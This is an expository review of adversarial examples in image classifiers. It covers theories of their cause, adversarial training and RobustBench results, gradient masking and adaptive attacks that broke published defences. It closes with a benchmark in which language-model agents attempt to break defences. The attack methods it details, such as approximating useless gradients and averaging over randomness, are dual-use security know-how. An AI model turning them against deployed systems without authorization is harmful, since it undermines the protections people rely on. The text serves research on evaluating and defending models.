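Perhaps the weights hardly matter, and any classifier that makes a few errors in a high-dimensional space must make an error close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a problem simple enough to analyse completely. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on.

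A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent, moving only along the inner sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In most tests with fewer dimensions, from 10 to 90, the attack found no errors by the end of training.

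Gilmer and his co-authors proved a limit for this problem. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, and p is at least half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.21.

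This is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 here. Errors would be farthest from the other points if they were all gathered in a cap around a pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of 0.10, and most other points lie just below that.

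The proof assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the data are spread evenly over the sphere. Gilmer's team showed that errors are avoidable on this problem by training a simpler network, whose units square their inputs, on an endless supply of points. It learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is nearly perfect on the spheres with a modest amount of data. With only a million training points, the squaring network got most of its 500 coefficients wrong, yet its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. The wrong coefficients cancel each other out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point in directions where they don't.

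The assumption that data is evenly spread fails for handwritten digits. Gilmer and his co-authors constructed a region containing about 1% of MNIST digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier with about the same error rate could therefore have errors five times as far away, so the geometry of MNIST alone does not explain why the network is so fragile.

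*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the same kind of geometry to noise added by the tester, so it needs no assumptions about the data. Suppose a tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture, and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. The noise moves the picture by an L2 distance of about 39, but at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, of an error. Errors under heavy noise therefore imply errors very close to many of the noisy copies. Ilyas and his co-authors accept this connection but object that it doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise.

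### Are they inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general theorem about pictures whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class: 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, and larger the more they bunch together. Take any classifier that assigns this class to no more than half of all possible pictures. Then for an L2 budget of ε, at least a share

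1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of the class's pictures either get a wrong label or are within ε of a picture that gets a different one.

If U is 1 and ε is 1, the share is 99.97%, and in a picture of 784 pixels an ε of 1 amounts to a change of only 0.036 on every pixel. But the result depends almost entirely on U. If the pictures of a class are spread evenly over half the range of each pixel, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3, which is a third of the way from black to white on every pixel. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real pictures. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. Under the L∞ norm, their theorem for pictures is much weaker still.

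The theorem also applies to every way of labelling pictures, including the way people do it. If it guaranteed that an invisible change could give most photographs of pandas a different label, this would be true of human labels too, but people still see a panda after invisible noise is added. U must therefore be too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about invisible changes to ordinary photographs. This means the theorem cannot explain the surprising adversarial examples, where the network's answer changes and people's answers don't.

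Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. They considered a "big MNIST", made by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that enlarging the digits does not change how vulnerable the best possible classifier is. Doubling the width and height of the digits doubles the L2 change an attacker needs, but it also doubles the L2 norm of the picture. They then compared 56 × 56 digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Both sets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

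*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a geometric argument about the network itself to prove that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of convolutional networks with random weights, of any fixed depth and any width. Because these networks are untrained, neither training nor patterns in the data can be the cause. But an untrained network does not classify inputs correctly to begin with, so the proof shows only that its output is extremely sensitive to small changes in the input, and training could in principle remove that sensitivity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep-learning theory, calls the geometric results a warning and concludes that they probably do not, on their own, explain adversarial examples in practice.

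### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and his co-authors proposed that a network fooled by an adversarial example is often using real information. In their account, a feature f is any number that can be computed from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every picture as harmfully as the budget allows. If y · f(x) averages 0.2 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every picture, the feature is useful but not robust, because its average under attack is −0.3 and it tends to point to the wrong class.

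Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any feature that helps, whether or not people can see it. If pictures contain useful features that a small change can reverse, the network will learn them, and an attacker can reverse them to make the network misclassify a picture.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

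1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. In one version the choice was random. In the other it was always the next class in a fixed order, so every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog".
3. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards the target class, so that the first network strongly favoured the target label. The L2 budget was 0.5, which is about 0.009 per value if spread evenly.
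4. They relabelled the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the set now contained clear pictures of birds labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
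| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version with fixed targets, the new network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, although it had never seen a correctly labelled picture. Guessing would score 10%, and a network that had learned only what people can see would call every bird a cat and score zero. The new network could only have learned "cat" from the small changes, so these must have contained something that is also present in real pictures of cats.

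In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features instead. For each picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. The resulting set should contain mostly the features that this network uses. Ordinary training on the new set gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 21.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 95.3% and 0%. The adversarially trained network reached 70.9% under attack, so much of its robustness did not carry over. Still, changing only the data made a network more robust, which suggests that the data are part of the cause.

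The explanation also accounts for transfer. Two networks that learn from similar pictures will pick up many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed targets. Adversarial examples from the first network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set. This result fits the theory, though five designs are a small sample.

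### Replies to the feature explanation

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to check these results and published their comments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises them. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each replicated the experiment with the wrong-looking labels. Since then, the dispute has been about what the result means.

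Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the small changes also carried faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear model on the altered pictures using only provably robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the set with random targets, so part of the original result does not come from fragile features. It reached only 6.8% on the set with fixed targets, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result stands.

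Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still classified them correctly. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, his examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but led a newly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples made by ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the wrong-label experiment by training a new network on his own examples, it classified only 2.5% of test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on ordinary ones. The network had learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

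He also built a problem in which the data have no fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, could be fooled on almost every test picture by a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. In this problem, overfitting is enough to cause adversarial examples, as some early explanations had guessed.

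Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so a network with no bugs would still be vulnerable. They added that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their account of transfer. The reply is fair, but their theory is then narrower than the title of their paper suggests.

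In the *Distill* discussion, Eric Wallace raised more doubt about what the experiment means. He found that a new network can also learn to classify real pictures from another network's ordinary training mistakes, or from its labels for pictures in an unrelated collection. A trained network's labels can evidently pass on much of what it has learned even when they look wrong to people, with or without adversarial changes to the pictures.

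Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. When networks learned from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing parts, fragile features were of little use, while robust features carried over well. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also found that AutoAttack could easily fool networks trained without labels on robust features alone, so cleaning the data may not be enough. Another paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. The problem would then lie in how the network stores features, not in the features themselves.

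### Too little data

Robust classification may take more training examples to learn than standard classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for some data. In their main model, each example in one class is a fixed pattern plus random noise, and the other class uses the same pattern with all its signs reversed.

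Suppose each example has 10,000 numbers, every entry in the shared pattern is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. A learner can use a single example as its list of weights. On a new example from the same class, the pattern adds about 10,000 to the score and the noise typically moves it by about 3,700, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values sum to about 48,500, so an attacker who may change each number by 0.5 can move the score by more than 24,000, which is enough to flip nearly every answer.

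If the learner averages 100 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks to a tenth. The absolute values of the weights now sum to about 10,200, so the attacker can move the score by only about 5,100, and nearly every answer stays the same. In general, Schmidt and colleagues showed that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in this model, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, and no learning algorithm can do much better.

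The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every value is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes small changes and is robust after one example. MNIST digits are nearly all black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network reduced the number of training digits it needed to be robust. This may be why robustness on MNIST came much sooner than on photographs. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures, as one would expect if it had too few examples.

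However, more data does not always close the gap. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution, and *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. Ilyas and colleagues add that in the model Schmidt and colleagues used, altered examples could not teach a new classifier the target class unless the attacker was very strong. Altered CIFAR-10 pictures did teach a new classifier the target class, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole cause.

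### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible unless someone presents one as the sole cause. Linearity describes how an attack adds up many weak effects, and some of those effects can come from fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the feature explanation also predicts a need for more data, because a network that must ignore fragile features can learn less from each picture.

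The explanation based on high-dimensional geometry is harder to reconcile with the others. Geometry does not make robustness impossible on real images, since adversarial training has produced partly robust networks. But it could still limit robustness at a level far above what current networks achieve.

Nakkiran's black and white pictures and the 2025 proof about random networks both show that adversarial examples can exist without a fragile feature in the data. The wrong-label experiment shows that the changes are not always meaningless accidents of one network. The feature explanation seems the best account of examples that transfer, while overfitting and the sensitivity of the network itself can account for some that don't. Researchers still dispute how much each contributes in an ordinary network, and the superposition proposal would change the distinction between a feature and a bug.

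### Do small changes affect people?

If adversarial changes contain real information about the target class, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns to interrupt processing. They chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog", for each picture. The team optimised the changes against ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred the picture to imitate the eye. The L∞ limit was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and large enough for the changes to be visible.

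A visible change could cause mistakes by making a picture harder to recognise, so the team also tested each change upside down, which keeps its strength but removes its effect on networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on the attacked pictures than on those with the upside-down change. In another test, neither of the answers offered was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the class that the team had altered the picture towards more often than chance.

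The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same design and number of participants, so it is probably not independent evidence. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Some of that increase may come from hidden details. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of control pictures.

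Their later experiments are more informative because they used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two slightly different versions of the same picture. In one experiment, the team altered one copy towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question was sometimes which copy looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Participants' choices shifted with the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less distorted copy.

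The effect was reliable but very small. At a budget of 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, people's choices were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. Even at 16/255, people asked only to name the object made few errors. Under the standard definition, these pictures are adversarial examples only for the network, because people's labels did not change.

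Earlier studies of people used more conspicuous images, such as patterns resembling television static, and reached conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often guess which label a machine had given. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell nearly to chance after controlling for the choice of images and of possible answers. It attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. That objection is weaker against the 2023 experiments, because both copies showed the same object and people chose differently from the same pair when asked different questions.

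Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures. They asked people to compare changes from self-attention networks, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, with changes from convolutional networks. People favoured the self-attention changes about 60% to 63% of the time. Those changes also followed the edges of objects more closely. These findings fit the idea that some adversarial changes carry information about the target class. They also mean that features people can use are less sharply separated from features only machines can use than Ilyas and colleagues suggested, although people give the faint patterns far less weight than networks do.

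## Defences tested by attack

None of these explanations has led to a complete fix, and most defences come without a proof that they work. Instead, their designers attack their own model, find that most of the attacks fail, and publish its robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to discredit a defence, while its designers would have to show that no attack works. A failed attack is therefore good evidence for a defence only if it would have succeeded against a weak one.

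Many published tests did not meet that standard. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had overturned by early 2025. Adversarial training is the main exception.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking the network while it learns and training it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min–max problem:

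minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. If the bracketed loss were small enough for every picture, no attack within the budget could succeed. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate it. A small loss under PGD therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is robust, and the defence has to be tested.

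For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one round of training went like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget.
3. Run seven steps of PGD against the network in its current state, with a step size of 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, still using the correct labels.
5. Hold those pictures fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss.
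6. Go on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

Step 5 treats the worst change δ as fixed, although it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

Step 3 adds the extra computation, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

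Adversarial training can fail badly when it uses an attack that takes less computation. When Mądry's team trained a network against the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this method produces and gained no resistance to PGD. Small networks that could learn the task from ordinary pictures gave the same answer to every picture when trained against PGD. Robustness takes a larger network because the network has to keep a whole box around each picture on the right side of the decision boundary, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures themselves.

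Testing a defence only with examples made to fool an undefended network can make it look much stronger than it is. The hardened CIFAR-10 network from 2017 correctly classified 87.3% of clean pictures and 86.0% of pictures altered to fool an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on pictures altered to fool a second hardened copy, and to 45.8% when it was attacked directly with 20 steps of PGD.

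### Progress on RobustBench

RobustBench, the public ranking, lists a standard AutoAttack score for each network and, where somebody has found a stronger attack, the lower score from that. These are its best CIFAR-10 entries by year of publication, at the same budget of 8/255:

| Year | Accuracy on clean pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
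| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The 2024 network was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the rankings in June 2026. Much of the improvement came with extra data, which fits the theory that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification. The 2024 network, for example, was trained on 300 million pictures made by image generators.

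Bartoldson and his co-authors wanted to know how far scale alone could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the fit, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The formula indicated that an earlier record-holding network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier one.

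The team forecasts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one way of training them. It is better evidence that these networks and this training method are nearing their limits than that robustness has a ceiling. The team calls for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

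The 90.46% human accuracy in that comparison is an estimate from a small study by the team. Three team members labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. The estimate assumes that people would get the other 7,371 right. The attack was also aimed at the network, so people might do worse against changes designed to fool humans.

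With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as no longer fitting their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The gap between the network and humans is about 17 points with or without these pictures, so mislabelling does not explain it.

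### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry's network would have reached 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures with ordinary training, so making it robust lowered its accuracy by about eight points. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors argued that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable when a network is made robust.

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and each input has one strong feature and 900 faint ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each faint feature averages only 0.1 in the direction of the class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging all 900 reduces the noise to 0.033, so the result has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move that average from +0.1 to −0.1, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time, but cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. A classifier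 that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack, while one that uses only the faint features scores 99.9% without an attack and 0.1% with one.

No classifier can be highly accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. In clean data, the strong feature contradicts the faint ones in about 5% of inputs, and a classifier that is 99% accurate must follow the faint features in at least four fifths of these. The attack creates the same contradiction in 95% of inputs, but with the faint features wrong, so the classifier gets at most about 19% right. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the inputs themselves.

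The loss of clean accuracy may be less extreme on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2018, so more data and computation have reduced the loss. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the remaining loss by comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones. An ordinary network similar to the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 reaches about 96% clean accuracy, roughly two points more than the robust model. This comparison understates the loss because the robust model had hundreds of millions of extra pictures. The best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.5%.

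The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, with half the budget, 30 robust models averaged 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average loss was 14 points for the ten robust models that Bunzel could match exactly to ordinary ones. Bunzel objects that papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of the ordinary model, so a company considering a robust model can't tell whether it would give up two points or ten.

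Designers can also choose how to balance clean accuracy against robustness. One RobustBench entry, which mixes the answers of an ordinary network and a robust one, classifies 95.19% of pictures correctly when they are clean and 69.71% under attack. Compared with the leader, it loses four points of robust accuracy and gains a point and a half of clean accuracy. Some newer methods still improve both. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses an image generator's internal signals as an extra guide during adversarial training. On ImageNet, this raised one network's clean accuracy from 74.67% to 76.86% and its robust accuracy from 54.88% to 55.53%.

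According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training also scales poorly to large models and fails to carry over from one threat model to another. For example, training a network against small changes to every pixel gives it little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

### Gradient masking

These drawbacks make defences that avoid adversarial training appealing. Many of them, such as defensive distillation, looked strong only because gradient masking left the attacker without a usable slope. The linear classifier from the fast gradient sign example provides a simpler case. It has 784 weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and gives a picture of a 3 a score of +0.8. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction lowers the score by 1.18 and flips the label.

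Now suppose a designer adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before it reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so every slope is zero and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. The test reports perfect robustness, yet the classifier is as fragile as before. If the pixel values lie evenly between the rounding levels, a change of 0.03 pushes 60% of the pixels to the next level, a jump of 0.05, and leaves the other 40% where they were. The average change after rounding is still 0.03, the score still falls by about 1.18, and the label still flips. (The rounding that helped on MNIST was much coarser. It turned every pixel fully black or white, so nearly all pixels were far from the point where the rounded value switches.)

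A small change repairs the attack. The attacker runs the picture forwards through the rounding step as usual, but computes the slopes as if that step returned its input unchanged. The slopes are then +0.05 and −0.05 again, with the signs the attack needs. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. It works for any step with useless gradients, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function with roughly the same output. They found that the smooth function should replace the step only when computing the slopes, because using it in both directions made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

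### Nine defences, then thirteen more

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence was claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence.

Some of the seven defences contained steps like the rounding above. Others changed the picture at random before classifying it, so each gradient reflected only one random draw. The team attacked these by averaging the gradient over many draws, the method that had produced the 3D-printed turtle. A third group passed the picture through a long loop of computation, which made gradients shrink to nothing or explode. An attacker can bypass the loop by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged.

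Within the threat model each paper had set, these attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing four to 0% accuracy and the other two to 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy, and the team counts it as partly broken. These figures are for the defences without adversarial training, which several of the papers had suggested adding. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% at half the budget.

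The same paper lists five warning signs of masking. None of them should occur if a gradient attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random guessing within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
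- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.

Designers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their defences did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had said the same when they proposed the signs.

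Defences continued to fail after researchers knew about masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and got past all of them. The defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defence. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The team chose these defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that peer review and developers' sincere attempts to break their own defences were not enough to catch the errors.

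Detectors, which try to recognise and reject attacked pictures, have done no better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them in one early paper.

### Rules for an adaptive evaluation

The following checklist draws on the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues and on what later breaks revealed:

1. State the threat model exactly, and report accuracy on clean pictures too.
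2. Attack the complete defence, including any filter, detector or random step. Replace steps that have no useful gradient, and average over randomness.
3. Use several kinds of attack, including some without gradients and some transferred from other models. If one of these beats the full-access attack, fix the full-access attack.
4. Plot accuracy against the budget, and check that it falls to zero.
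5. Add steps and restarts until the result stops changing.
6. Run the attack on a model that is known to be breakable, and check that it succeeds.
7. Save the altered pictures, and use a separate program to check their size and test them on the original defence.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their 2019 list are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it without thought is likely to do harm. Researchers can also easily be too lenient when checking their own work against it. For example, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the list item by item and counts the standard Carlini–Wagner attack as adaptive, alongside an attack trained against the paper's own model.

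Software can automate some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens a model for signs of masking before the main attacks, partly by comparing attacks with and without access to the model. But neither Auto-ART nor AutoAttack can design a new attack to fit a new defence. For example, one model near the top of the RobustBench table is the 2024 leader with an operation called MeanSparse added after training, which raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. Bunzel's comparison still lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust model, at 75.28%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attacked with adversarial examples made against the network it was based on.

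### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to work without adversarial training. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds the stack to a network. Separate classifiers score each class using the network's internal layers. A rule named CrossMax combines these scores by shifting them so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking the third-highest score for each class.

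The reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defence had also passed AutoAttack. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with the features of a cat, as it does with adversarially trained networks. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original evaluation. They gave the network a new last layer, trained so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original attack on it. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence meant little. They then built a stronger attack in stages, with a budget of 8/255:

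| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

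Plain PGD with enough steps beat AutoAttack, and the largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from omitting CrossMax when computing the attack. Combining this attack with a second one lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each figure comes from only 100 images, averaged over ten runs, but the drop is far larger than the uncertainty of two or three points. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with the released code. The larger versions in the original paper, some of which added adversarial training, were not public, so their robustness remains untested.

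None of the techniques was new, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence has become mostly a matter of applying known methods rigorously. Their own first attempt was not rigorous enough, because it ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's allowed change from the previous one's output, so the total change came to ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and the corrected version came with a separate program for checking the final pictures, which is the last item on the checklist above.

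### Can AI agents do the testing?

If breaking a defence takes known methods and patience, a language-model agent might be able to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test this. The benchmark gives an agent the defence's code, optionally the paper, 1,000 pictures and a budget. The agent alters the pictures and succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

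To collect real defences, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that proposed distinct defences and had public code. Most of that code still did not run after a few hours of work. The final benchmark contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrites published ideas in clean, simple code.

The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends that to PGD. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Of the 51 real defences, the Claude 3.7 agent got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. The fast gradient sign method worked on 13 and PGD on 11. In one case, the agent got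 past a step that had no gradient by substituting a sum of the pixels, which was useless for finding errors. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

In the conference version, four months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 79% and 30% for Claude Opus 4, and 87% and 37% for a combination of agents. These results weaken the claim in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since an agent can do some of the tuning that a fixed program cannot. They don't refute it, because attacks without gradients can break some of the defences, and halving a defence's accuracy is easier than finding out how robust it is.

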